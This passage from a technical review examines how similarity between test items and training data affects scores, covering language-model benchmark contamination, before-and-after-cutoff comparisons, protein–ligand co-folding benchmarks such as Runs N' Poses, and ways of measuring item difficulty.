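Timing and scale also matter. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* put copies of MATH, a set of competition problems, into the pretraining data of small models with up to 344 million parameters. Scores rose through superficial memorisation rather than generalisation. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* found that a model can forget a test item even after seeing it 144 times if enough other training data follows. The amount needed was more than five times what the standard Chinchilla rule recommends for a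 model's size, and many modern models train on more than that. A test item can therefore be close to the training data by any measure and still give the model no advantage.

### Practising the type of test

If practising a few murder mysteries makes a model better at murder mysteries in general, then developers can raise a benchmark score without training on anything close to a particular item. They might, for example, add exam-style questions to the pretraining data, or choose the mixture of training text that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show that it distorts comparisons between models.

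They compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention such methods. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted the equation

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is the computation used for pretraining, and c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. This lead was 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

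The team then trained every model on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained much more from this training than newer ones, presumably because the newer ones had already had similar training. Giving the training to the older models alone produced leads about as large as the original ones.

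Another experiment separates learning the format from learning the mathematics or the facts, which this one doesn't do. The benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag usually score a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In that format, newer and older models scored within about a point of each other. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead listed the possible answers and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Removing the list of options from MMLU made the newer models' lead there almost disappear. A model that had memorised the answers to MMLU should have kept some advantage in both formats, so most of the lead seems to have come from skill at multiple-choice questions.

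Such practice helps with both near and far cases, raising a and b together in the notation above, so a split within one benchmark can't detect it. Changing the format or giving all models the same practice can reveal its effect. These results cover models up to early 2024 that hadn't had much post-training, although the team found similar effects in 36 chat and instruction-following models and on five more benchmarks.

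### Rewriting a benchmark

Researchers can also write a new benchmark in the same style as an existing one and compare the scores, instead of splitting the existing one. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) does this for GSM8K. Its new benchmark, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from language models.

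This comparison only works if the new test, GSM1k, is as hard as the old one, GSM8K. The team asked for the same distribution of solution steps and discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched too. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems, which suggests that GSM1k is, if anything, slightly easier. Two language models with training data from before GSM8K scored about the same on both tests.

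The models with the largest drops scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of its problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

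The strongest models may have lost so little because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models had become good enough at arithmetic that having seen the problems no longer mattered. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

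Memorisation explains only part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability. The developers of the Llemma models had found a few GSM8K problems in the models' public training data, yet those models showed almost no drop. The team suggests that some developers collected training data similar to the benchmark, or picked the version of their model that scored best on it.

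GSM1k can also understate the effect of training, for the same reason a split can. Its writers each worked from three GSM8K examples and imitated them so closely that people could hardly tell the two sets apart. A model trained on GSM8K-style problems would therefore keep most of its advantage on GSM1k. The drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k measures the benefit of having seen particular problems, but not the benefit of training on similar ones.

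### When similar text doesn't help

The studies described so far looked at duplicates or at practice for a particular test. In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) asked more broadly whether a model does better on a task or an item if its pretraining data contain similar text. They used models with up to 7 billion parameters and two public pretraining datasets, the Pile and C4.

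Similarity to the training data mattered when the researchers kept the task the same and changed the language. A model trained mostly on English was best at sorting forum posts in English and got worse as the researchers translated more of each post. However, similarity did not predict which tasks in BIG-bench Lite, a varied benchmark, a model would do well on. None of the 30 correlations the researchers computed was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of statistical tests.

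That negative result is weaker than it sounds, because with fewer than 20 tasks and such a strict correction, only a correlation of about 0.7 or more would have counted as significant. Flan-T5, the best-performing model, came close, with a correlation of 0.67 for the measure based on pairs of adjacent words, in the direction that the similarity hypothesis predicts.

The result for individual items is harder to dismiss. Within each task, the items the model answered correctly were no closer to their best match in the pretraining data than the items it got wrong. This was also true for a model the researchers fine-tuned on the tasks, whether they measured closeness to the pretraining data or the fine-tuning data.

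One likely explanation is that these measures capture the wrong kind of similarity. A text can share a question's vocabulary without containing its answer or the method for solving it. For example, when Yauney and colleagues asked the model whether forum posts had appeared before or after noon, the similarity to the training data was nearly the same as in the sorting task, but accuracy fell to chance. Different similarity measures also failed to correlate with one another. The findings of Kambhatla and colleagues on classification tasks fit this explanation, since a similar training example helped mainly when it had the right label.

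Another possible explanation is that differences in difficulty swamp the effect of similarity. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) avoids that problem by holding the test fixed and changing the training data. It trains models from scratch on different collections of text and measures how well the words in each collection match those in a benchmark, using the unigram cross-entropy

H = −(q₁ log p₁ + … + qₙ log pₙ)

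where qᵢ is the share of the benchmark's words that are word i, and pᵢ is that word's share of the training text. H is low when words that are common in the benchmark are also common in the training text. On every benchmark tested, models did better when they had trained on text with a lower H. Choosing documents so as to lower H also raised accuracy, which suggests that the relationship is causal.

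*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a simple classifier to recognise the top 10%, and uses the classifier to filter the pretraining data. Neither of these studies contradicts Yauney and colleagues, who compared different tests or items for the same model. Together, the findings suggest that making the training data more like a test raises the score on it, but that text similarity does little to predict which items a given model will get right.

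### Recent models before and after their training cutoff

Studies that compare recent models' scores on items from before and after the training cutoff have had mixed results.

*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tests nine recent models on puzzles posted online, with answers verified by the community. All nine did worse on puzzles from after the cutoff than on those from 2020 or earlier.

| Model | Posted in 2020 or earlier | Posted after the cutoff | Drop |
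|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76.7% | 66.7% | 10.0 |
| Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 60.7% | 6.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 63.6% | 56.0% | 7.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 63.6% | 53.5% | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.3% | 53.6% | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 56.5% | 32.0% | 24.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 54.9% | 36.5% | 18.4 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 49.7% | 33.9% | 15.8 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.6% | 19.6% | 10.0 |

Only 56 puzzles came from after the cutoff, so each drop has a standard error of about 8 points. Only the drops for Grok 4.7, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 are more than twice that. All nine models dropped, but this is weak evidence that training had inflated the old scores, because the models faced the same new puzzles and a slightly harder batch would have lowered every score. The paper leaves open whether training inflated the scores on old puzzles or whether the new ones are harder, especially for weaker models. The order of the models barely changed,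 though Grok fell from sixth to eighth.

Drops of a similar size occur in forecasting, where the training data may include an event's outcome. On the prediction-market questions Douven used, every model with enough questions from before its training cutoff did better on those than on later ones, by 5 to 26 points. The two Gemini models also gave more extreme probabilities for the earlier questions, as expected if their training data included some of the outcomes.

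*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) splits programming tasks by release date and tests GPT-4o, an older model, in four languages. In Java, the model solved 52.0% of the tasks released before its training cutoff but only 32.8% of the later ones. In Scala, it solved 35.8% of the earlier tasks and 21.6% of the later ones. Its scores stayed low but stable in OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data. If the newer tasks were simply harder, we might expect scores to fall in all four languages. However, the OCaml and Haskell scores had less room to fall, so this evidence for contamination is suggestive at best.

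Two other studies found no such drop. *ORQA* (2026) tests professional knowledge, and 14 of its 15 models did at least as well on items with sources from after their training cutoff as on earlier items. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored only 2.1 points lower on the later items. The comparison is almost useless for the newest models, since GPT-5.4 had just three later items. *Test of Time* has more data around each cutoff, and it found no consistent decline in mathematics or physics accuracy, even over the two to five months on either side.

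These results may differ because the dates refer to different things. An old puzzle, programming task or forecasting question may have been online with its answer. In *ORQA* and *Test of Time*, the date is that of the source researchers used to make the question. A model could have trained on an old source without seeing the question, so items from before the cutoff are not necessarily near cases. This explanation fits all five studies, but they also differ in subject, models and sample size.

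The pattern that Lewis and colleagues found in 2020 still appears in some recent tests, but it is much milder. BART could answer almost no questions with unseen answers, while GPT-6.1 Sol solved two thirds of the puzzles from after its cutoff. The GSM1k finding that the strongest models lose least also holds up fairly well. In *Puzzling-Bench*, the five models with the best scores on old puzzles lost 6 to 10 points on newer ones, and the next three lost 16 to 24. Haiku 4.5 is only a partial exception, because its 10-point loss was a third of its score. The item-by-item result of Yauney and colleagues is harder to check on current models, because doing so requires searching the pretraining data.

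Comparing results from before and after a model's training cutoff is also getting harder. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code generation, notes that the latest models have cutoffs in mid-2026, which leaves only a few months of new tasks. It found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot. Some developers give separate dates for different stages of training. Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data end in September 2025, but its post-training data run to May 2026, so an evaluator who used the earlier date could wrongly count tasks from the eight months in between as far from the training data.

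## Do molecular structure models succeed on complexes unlike their training examples?

Programs that predict molecular structures learn mainly from a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB). Outsiders can therefore measure how close a test case is to the training data with much less guesswork than for language models, since few language model developers publish their training data. Performance on unfamiliar complexes matters in drug discovery because chemists often want predictions for proteins and molecules that nobody has studied together.

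Many drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein and change how it works. Such a molecule is called a ligand, the hollow it fits into is the binding pocket, and its position and shape there are its pose. A protein bound to its ligand is a complex. Docking programs start from a known protein structure, try many poses and rank them using approximate physics. Co-folding programs, such as AlphaFold 3 from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, are neural networks that predict the structures of the protein and the ligand together. They need only the protein's amino acid sequence and the ligand's chemical structure, so they must also predict the shape of the pocket.

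### When does a predicted pose count as correct?

Evaluators line up the predicted pocket with the one found by experiment, then measure how far each ligand atom is from its true position. If the distances are d₁ to dₙ, the root-mean-square deviation is

RMSD = √((d₁² + … + dₙ²) / n)

A pose usually counts as correct if its RMSD is within 2 ångströms (Å), a little more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. RMSD squares the distances, so large errors get extra weight. A ligand with 18 atoms off by 0.5 Å and two off by 5 Å has an RMSD of 1.65 Å and passes, but it would fail if four of the 20 atoms were off by 5 Å.

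A prediction can have a low RMSD even when it models the pocket badly. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) therefore also requires a contact score (LDDT-PLI) above 0.8. This score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a prediction reproduces the distances between the ligand's atoms and the protein atoms around it. In the paper's tests, 8.3% of predictions passed on RMSD but failed on contacts. One of them had an RMSD of 1.63 Å and a contact score of 0.43.

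### The Runs N' Poses benchmark

Škrinjar and colleagues built a benchmark called Runs N' Poses from 2,600 complexes that the PDB released between October 2021 and January 2025. They kept only good-quality structures from X-ray crystallography, and only one complex for each combination of ligands and closely related proteins. They tested four co-folding programs, AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1, whose training data all end on 30 September 2021. Each program made 25 predictions per complex, and the main score counts only the one with the highest confidence score. Some programs failed on some complexes, so the main comparison covers the 2,311 ligands for which all four produced a result.

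The team measured the similarity of a test complex to a training complex as

similarity = pocket coverage × pose overlap

Pocket coverage is the percentage of amino acids around the test ligand that line up with amino acids around the training ligand. Pose overlap runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the two ligands, in their bound shapes, fill the same space and have the same chemical features in the same places. The similarity is the product of the two, so 90% coverage and an overlap of 0.6 give 54. An almost identical ligand (0.95) in a mostly different pocket (15%) gets only 14. As with the measures for text, a test case's closeness is its highest similarity to any training example.

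Earlier tests used simpler rules. AlphaFold 3's developers, for example, limited protein sequence similarity to 40% and the chemical similarity of ligands to 85%. Škrinjar and colleagues found many complexes below these limits that still had a training example with nearly the same pocket and pose. But their own measure needs the true pose, so a chemist can't compute it for a new complex before doing the experiment.

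All four programs did worse the less a complex resembled the training data. In *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, Walters describes the decline as almost linear and notes that below a similarity of 80, success rates drop clearly under the 80 to 90% that most co-folding papers report. For a re-analysis in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) sorted the cases by the chemical similarity of the ligand alone. Averaged over seven co-folding models, 80.8% of the top predictions were correct in the most similar tenth of cases, compared with 24.9% in the least similar tenth.

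The decline persisted under several changes to the analysis. It appeared with RMSD as the only criterion, and for both large and small pockets. The benchmark contains some large families, including 171 structures of one coronavirus enzyme, but the decline also appeared when Škrinjar and colleagues grouped similar complexes into clusters and kept one from each. Using the true pose to choose the best of the 25 predictions raised the success rates but didn't remove the decline, so for many complexes unlike the training data, the programs produced no correct pose among the 25.

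Each program predicted the shape of the pocket fairly accurately in at least 90% of cases, so most failures were not due to errors in predicting the protein. Even for complexes with similarities from 30 to 40, the closest training example shared on average more than 60% of the protein's sequence and 80% of the pocket. Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is an unfamiliar pose in a familiar pocket. Physical plausibility, such as having no overlapping atoms, hardly depended on similarity. Among correct poses, about 67% passed the plausibility checks for complexes with similarities below 50, and 72% for those above 50.

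### Are the far cases simply harder?

A complex unlike the training examples might be difficult for other reasons, such as an unusually flexible ligand. To check this, Škrinjar and colleagues ran five other methods on complexes with one protein and one ligand, leaving out very common ligands. The comparison covers 727 complexes and scores every method, including AlphaFold 3, on the best of its 25 poses.

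| Method | Protein shape | Location of the pocket | Success on far cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Predicted | Predicted | Much lower than on near ones |
| Redocking | True | True | About the same as on near ones |
| Docking into AlphaFold 3's protein | Predicted by AlphaFold 3 | Predicted by AlphaFold 3 | Lower |
| The same, with the true location | Predicted by AlphaFold 3 | True | Lower |
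| Docking into a protein modelled on the closest training example | Modelled | True | Lower |
| Copying the closest training pose | Modelled | From the training ligand | Lower |

Redocking removes the ligand from the experimental structure and uses a docking program, Glide, to try to put it back. Glide succeeded about equally often at every level of similarity to the training examples, so once the pocket has the right shape, fitting the ligand is no harder in complexes unlike those examples than in similar ones.

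Redocking uses the true shape of the pocket, so it doesn't rule out every kind of difficulty. A pocket often changes shape slightly when a ligand binds, and co-folding programs have to predict that change. When Glide docked ligands into AlphaFold 3's predicted protein instead of the true one, its success again depended on similarity to the training data, even though it was given the pocket's true location. Small errors in the pocket's shape seem to be the main reason. The pockets in far cases might be harder to predict because the training data contain nothing like them, or because they change shape more. Redocking can't distinguish these two explanations.

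The last method in the table is the molecular version of the nearest-neighbour baseline. It has four steps:

1. Find the training complex most similar to the test complex, and model the test protein on it.
2. Find the largest part that the test ligand and the training ligand have in common.
3. Generate 25 shapes for the test ligand, and place that shared part where it sits in the training complex.
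4. Adjust each pose slightly to remove clashes with the protein.

On near cases, this simple copying came close to AlphaFold 3, especially when RMSD was the only criterion. It fell further behind when the contact score also counted, because the small adjustments in the last step disturb the distances between ligand and protein. AlphaFold 3 therefore improves on copying in near cases, mostly in the fine detail. The copying method also has an advantage that no real user would have, because the team used the true pose to find the closest training complex. The result shows that copying would be enough for many near cases, but it doesn't show that AlphaFold 3 works by copying.

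The few successes on far cases are partly explained by ligands that are very common in the PDB, such as cofactors (helper molecules that many enzymes need) and relatives of amino acids and nucleotides. A complex can count as far because its pocket is new, even though the training data contain the same ligand in a hundred other pockets. When Škrinjar and colleagues removed ligands with more than 100 close relatives in the training data, the decline became more linear, because most of the successes at low similarity had come from these ligands. A measure based only on the single best match misses this repeated exposure, just as it would miss the repetition of a fact across many documents in a language model's training data.

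### Near cases that fail and far cases that succeed

Similarity to the training data predicts success only moderately well for an individual complex. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect prediction, the correct one has the higher similarity about 77% of the time, according to Broster and colleagues, compared with 50% by chance.

Similarity to the training data does not always predict whether a model succeeds. The complex with PDB code 7LY6 has a similarity of 4.6, yet every model got all 25 predictions right. For 7UY4 the similarity is 90.2, but four of six models never produced a correct pose. Counting each model's 25 predictions for a complex as one set, 367 sets had a similarity of at least 80 but contained no correct pose.

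Agreement among a model's predictions was a better guide to correctness than similarity to the training data. Broster and colleagues scored how tightly the 25 poses cluster, and this score was higher for the correct prediction about 87% of the time. When similarity was low but agreement was high, 169 of 205 top predictions were correct (82%), compared with 65 of 212 (31%) when similarity was high but agreement was low. Chemists can also use agreement on new complexes because, unlike the similarity measure, it doesn't require the true pose.

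Models can fail on complexes close to their training data because other training examples outweigh the closest one. Walters describes a study by Eva Nittinger and colleagues at AstraZeneca of 16 proteins, each with a known main pocket and a known secondary pocket. Co-folding programs usually did well on ligands that bind in the main pocket, but they often put ligands that bind in the secondary pocket there too, although the correct structures were old enough to have been in the training data. Nittinger points out that most PDB structures of these proteins have a ligand in the main pocket, and Walters suggests that this may explain the error. Such a case would score near 100 on the similarity measure used in Runs N' Poses, because the best match is the complex itself.

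### Why were scores on PoseBusters so high?

Before Runs N' Poses, developers mostly reported results on PoseBusters, a set of 308 complexes. Škrinjar and colleagues found that 87% of these complexes have a similarity above 50 to the training data, which they think explains the high scores. Their own benchmark, Runs N' Poses, isn't balanced either, since 75% of its ligands are above 50.

The average score weights the success rate in each group by that group's share of the cases, so it changes with the mix. Suppose a program succeeds on 80% of cases above 50 and 30% of those below. It would score 0.87 × 80 + 0.13 × 30 = 73.5% on PoseBusters and 67.5% on Runs N' Poses. On a project where only a quarter of the complexes are above 50, it would score 42.5%.

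Selecting complexes by release date did little to prevent this. Walters points out that crystallographers often add structures to the PDB that are nearly the same as existing ones. Eight PoseBusters complexes are almost identical to structures from before 2021. Some PoseBusters complexes even predate the training cutoff. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), a study of how AlphaFold 3 runs on different hardware, drew 60 complexes from the benchmark and found that 21 were old enough to be in the program's training data. Some later evaluations drop these older complexes. For example, *Pearl* (Dobles, Jovic and colleagues, 2025) kept only PoseBusters structures released from October 2021 onwards. That removes exact copies of training examples but not near copies.

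Runs N' Poses has a milder problem with dates, because researchers can deposit a structure in the PDB long before its release. In *BioEmu2*, Gastegger, Foster and colleagues (2026) removed 584 complexes deposited by the cutoff but released later when they tested their own model.

### Do newer models do better on far cases?

More training data can raise a program's average score without making it better on complexes unlike its training data. Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, trained on PDB structures up to June 2023, which added more than 25,000 entries. Škrinjar and colleagues tested both programs on complexes released after that date and measured each complex's similarity to each program's training data. Many complexes that were far from Boltz-1's training data were closer to Boltz-2's. At a given level of similarity, however, Boltz-2 showed no clear improvement over Boltz-1.

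In the earlier notation for average scores, the extra data changed the shares wᵢ but had little visible effect on the success rates pᵢ. The extra data still helps a chemist whose complex now has a close match, but not one whose complex is still unlike anything in the PDB. The test could have missed a modest gain, because it started with only 1,028 complexes, few of them far from Boltz-2's training data.

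An average score alone isn't enough to tell where a newer program has improved. Dobles and colleagues at the company Genesis Molecular AI report that their program Pearl succeeded on 85.2% of the Runs N' Poses complexes released after June 2023, compared with 74.4% for AlphaFold 3. They counted the best of five predictions from each program and required physical plausibility instead of the contact score. Most complexes in the benchmark resemble training examples, so a lead of that size could come entirely from those complexes.

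Results for the lowest band, with similarities from 0 to 20, are more informative. Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, tested four programs on the 90 ligands in this band and on FoldBench, another benchmark with the same two criteria for success.

| Program | FoldBench, protein–ligand cases (526) | Runs N' Poses, lowest band (90) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 61.2% | 28.9% |
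| ESMFold2 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| Protenix | 62.7% | 21.1% |
| OpenDDE | 55.3% | 15.6% |

Neither ESMFold2 nor OpenDDE, both from 2026, beat AlphaFold 3 on complexes far from the training data. The differences between the top programs mean little, since ESMFold2 trailed AlphaFold 3 by only one ligand, or 1.1 percentage points. The drop from FoldBench to the lowest-similarity band is much larger, at 32 to 42 points, although the two sets may differ in other ways. Jang and colleagues built a method that combines the internal representations of all four programs. It raised ESMFold2's score by 3.4 points on FoldBench but solved only one more ligand in the lowest-similarity band.

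In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that its drug-design system, IsoDDE, had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy in the lowest band. Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* gives the success rates as 50% and 23.3%, citing the company's technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*. If the company used the same 90 ligands as Jang and colleagues, IsoDDE succeeded on 45 and AlphaFold 3 on 21, a difference far too large to be chance. AlphaFold 3's score differs by more than five points between the company's test and Jang and colleagues' test, so details of the set-up matter, but they are unlikely to account for a 27-point lead.

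IsoDDE's result shows that the low success rates on cases unlike the training data were not a fixed limit, but similarity to that data may still matter. In the same report, IsoDDE scored 76.0% on FoldBench's protein–ligand cases and AlphaFold 3 scored 64.9%. IsoDDE's success rate is therefore 26 points lower in the lowest similarity band than on FoldBench, compared with 42 points lower for AlphaFold 3. A full comparison would need IsoDDE's success rate in every band.

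It's also unclear how far these cases were from IsoDDE's training data. The similarity bands in Runs N' Poses are based only on structures in the public PDB up to September 2021. If the company also trained on private structures, some complexes in the lowest band could have had close matches among them. The technical report gives few details of the system's design or training, and Scientific American reported that scientists who build open-source tools can only guess how to get similar results. Until the company publishes its training data, or at least each test case's similarity to that data, outsiders can't tell how much of the gain comes from better generalisation.

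### New ligands in a familiar pocket

*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Runs N' Poses. Kim, Correy and colleagues had spent years looking for drugs against Mac1, part of a protein in the virus that causes Covid-19. They had crystal structures of Mac1 with 551 different ligands, of which 489 were good enough to use as a reference. The structures were unpublished, so no program could have trained on them.

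| Program | Poses within 2 Å |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | About 70% |
| Chai-1 | About 70% |
| Boltz-2 | 53% |
| DOCK3.7 (docking) | 40% |

Kim and colleagues then found the training ligand most similar to each test ligand. They used two measures, the percentage of atoms in the largest shared substructure and a fingerprint similarity. A chemical fingerprint lists the small fragments a molecule contains, and the similarity is the number of fragments two molecules share divided by the number found in either. Many of the test ligands scored only about 0.2, no higher than expected for unrelated molecules. Neither measure correlated meaningfully with the error of AlphaFold 3's poses. The program placed some ligands within 1 Å even though they scored low on both measures.

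The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. Runs N' Poses has hundreds of different pockets, while every Mac1 ligand binds in the same one. Up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 structures were public before the training cutoffs, so pocket coverage in the Runs N' Poses formula would be close to 100% for all the Mac1 ligands, and only the pose overlap could vary.

Many of the Mac1 ligands probably had high pose overlap with the training data too. A chemical fingerprint ignores how a molecule sits in the pocket, so two ligands can share few fragments but occupy the same space and touch the same parts of the protein. Kim and colleagues describe several contacts that recur across their ligands, most of which belong to four structural families. Škrinjar and colleagues found that ligands with low fingerprint similarity can have nearly the same pose. Many Mac1 ligands may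 therefore be far from the training data by fingerprint but near it by the measure in Runs N' Poses. Calculating the pose overlap for the 489 structures would test this.

The choice of measure probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Broster and colleagues found a large difference in success across the many proteins in Runs N' Poses, even when they measured closeness to the training data by chemical similarity alone. One reason could be that similar ligands tend to bind in similar pockets across different proteins, so chemical similarity partly indicates whether the pocket is familiar. In the Mac1 study the pocket is always the same, so that part of the effect disappears.

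AlphaFold 3 did much worse when the pocket took an unusual shape. In 19 of the Mac1 structures, part of the protein's backbone had flipped, and AlphaFold 3 predicted this in only four. In another 20, a loop had moved by about 8 Å, and it predicted none of these shifts. It often placed the ligand correctly anyway, which should be difficult for a physics-based method if the pocket is wrong. Kim and colleagues see this as a sign that the program has learned typical patterns of contact more than the underlying physics.

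The comparison with docking also depends on the set-up. DOCK3.7 had to use one protein structure, from a complex with an earlier Mac1 ligand, for every test ligand. This is more realistic than redocking, where the program gets the exact shape of the pocket, and it probably explains part of docking's low score. The success criterion was easier to meet than in Runs N' Poses because it didn't include the contact score. Boltz-2's result is surprising because its later cutoff means it could have trained on more Mac1 structures than the other two.

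For a chemist, the relevant study depends on the stage of the project. Improving a known series of molecules against a well-studied protein is like the Mac1 test, where co-folding works fairly well. Starting on a new protein is more like predicting the complexes in Runs N' Poses that are least similar to the training data. Walters notes that developers of co-folding programs tend to think most drug discovery resembles the first situation, while many others in the field think most of the effort goes into new targets. He expects the truth to be in between.

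### Peptides

Peptides are short chains of amino acids that can also work as drugs. In *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction*, Fonteyne, Badr and colleagues (2026) compared three co-folding programs with two docking programs on 57 protein–peptide complexes from before the training cutoffs and 57 from after June 2023. They sorted the newer complexes by how closely they resembled older structures.

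Co-folding was more accurate when the training data contained related complexes. When it didn't, the docking program HADDOCK beat all three co-folding programs. Boltz-2 had the highest accuracy on the old complexes but lost more accuracy than AlphaFold 3 on new ones without close relatives in the training data. A benchmark made up mostly of complexes similar to the training data would therefore have ranked the programs in the wrong order for someone designing a completely new peptide.

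This evidence is thinner than that from Runs N' Poses. The 57 newer complexes are spread over four levels of similarity, an average of about 14 per level, so a few complexes could change the ranking of the programs. For at least the older complexes, the team also used the known structures to tell the docking programs where the peptide binds.

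## What makes a test case hard, and what do results show when split by difficulty?

Škrinjar and colleagues used redocking to check whether complexes unlike the training data were harder regardless of method. Questions and programming tasks have no equivalent physical check, so evaluators measure their difficulty in other ways.

| Yardstick | How evaluators get it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert label | Someone reads the case and rates it | The rater may misjudge what others find hard |
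| Human solving time | Skilled people do the task against the clock | It costs a lot, especially for long tasks |
| Structural feature | They count something in the case, such as reasoning steps | The feature may have little to do with difficulty |
| Failures of a panel | They run many models and see which ones fail | Faulty cases look hard, and the result depends on the panel |

The questions a panel of models gets wrong should be the best guide to what a similar model will find hard, but failures alone don't show whether a question is hard or defective. In *OenoBench*, Khudov (2026) tested 16 model configurations on questions about wine, and all 16 got the same 97 questions wrong. Khudov removed 54 of these, more than half, for defects such as a wrong answer key or duplicate options.

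### Why not just count the failures?

A question's raw failure rate depends on which models were tested. Suppose half of a group of strong models fail question X, and half of a group of weak models fail question Y. Both questions have a failure rate of 50%, but X is harder.

The Rasch model avoids this problem because it takes the ability of the test-takers into account. With θ again for the model's ability, and the question's difficulty b in place of its easiness β (b = −β), the equation becomes

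P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. If the strong models have an ability of 2 and the weak ones an ability of −1, then X has a difficulty of 2 and Y has a difficulty of −1. For a new model with an ability of 1, the chances of success are

- on X, σ(1 − 2) = σ(−1) = 27%
- on Y, σ(1 + 1) = σ(2) = 88%

The two groups need some questions in common, because otherwise nothing puts their abilities on the same scale.

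If every model attempts every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as their raw failure rates. It is still useful because it predicts how likely a given model is to answer a given question correctly, and because its units mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. One extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, whether that raises the chance of success from 50% to 73% or from 88% to 95%.

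### Labels that don't match the results

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) tested 12 models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. The questions were labeled easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps. The 160 easy questions required finding one piece of information, the 182 medium ones required combining clauses or calculating, and the 64 hard ones involved several regulations or complex arithmetic. Only three of the 12 models were less accurate on medium questions than on easy ones and less accurate still on hard ones.

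That is hardly better than chance. Three groups can come in six orders, so labels unrelated to difficulty would produce a steady decline for about two of 12 models. The labels may still contain some information, because noise could hide a small decline. An accuracy of 80% on 64 questions has a standard error of 5 points.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the sharpest decline, from 83.1% on easy questions to 68.8% on hard ones, under a rule that compared its answers with a reference text. It scored 76.1% overall by that rule, but 94.8% when another language model judged whether the answers were right. Some of Gemini's decline may therefore reflect how it wrote its answers.

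The type of question predicted difficulty better. The models averaged 84.0% on interpreting rules, 77.8% on questions about dates and 67.2% on calculations, and the types that were hard for one model were mostly hard for the others. A person without financial training also did worst on calculations. But a high average doesn't always mean the questions are easy. The models averaged 91.5% on whether two passages contradict each other, but always answering "no" would have scored 85.5%.

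Difficulty labels can also change a lot with the rater. In Khudov's wine benchmark, the original labels put only 14% of the questions in the two hardest of four levels. A Gemini model then re-rated the questions and changed 1,259 labels, which raised that share to 51%. With the new labels, accuracy fell from 93.6% at the easiest level to 58.7% at the hardest. The new labels track which questions models tend to get wrong, but a wine student might not agree with them.

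### What makes an MMLU question hard?

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, tried to predict difficulty from the text of a question. They first estimated how hard each of MMLU's 14,042 questions is from the answers of 1,000 open-weight models, which are models that anyone can download. Their equation adds a discrimination value, a, which is high if a question separates strong models from weak ones sharply:

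P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

When Paquin and Jain randomly split the 1,000 models into two groups of 500 and estimated difficulty separately for each group, the two sets of estimates nearly matched, with a correlation of 0.992. But many of the models are closely related, and they include only 50 combinations of model family and size. The estimates might agree less if the models were more varied.

They then measured nine features of each question's text, including the length of its chain of logical operations, the complexity of its sentences, the rarity of its words and the density of names. The table gives the percentage of variation in difficulty that each predictor explained on questions not used for fitting.

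| Predictor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.6% |
| The nine text features | 3.3% |
| A neural network that reads the question and the options | 12.7% |
| The subject (one of 57) | 13.5% |
| The network and the subject together | 16.0% |

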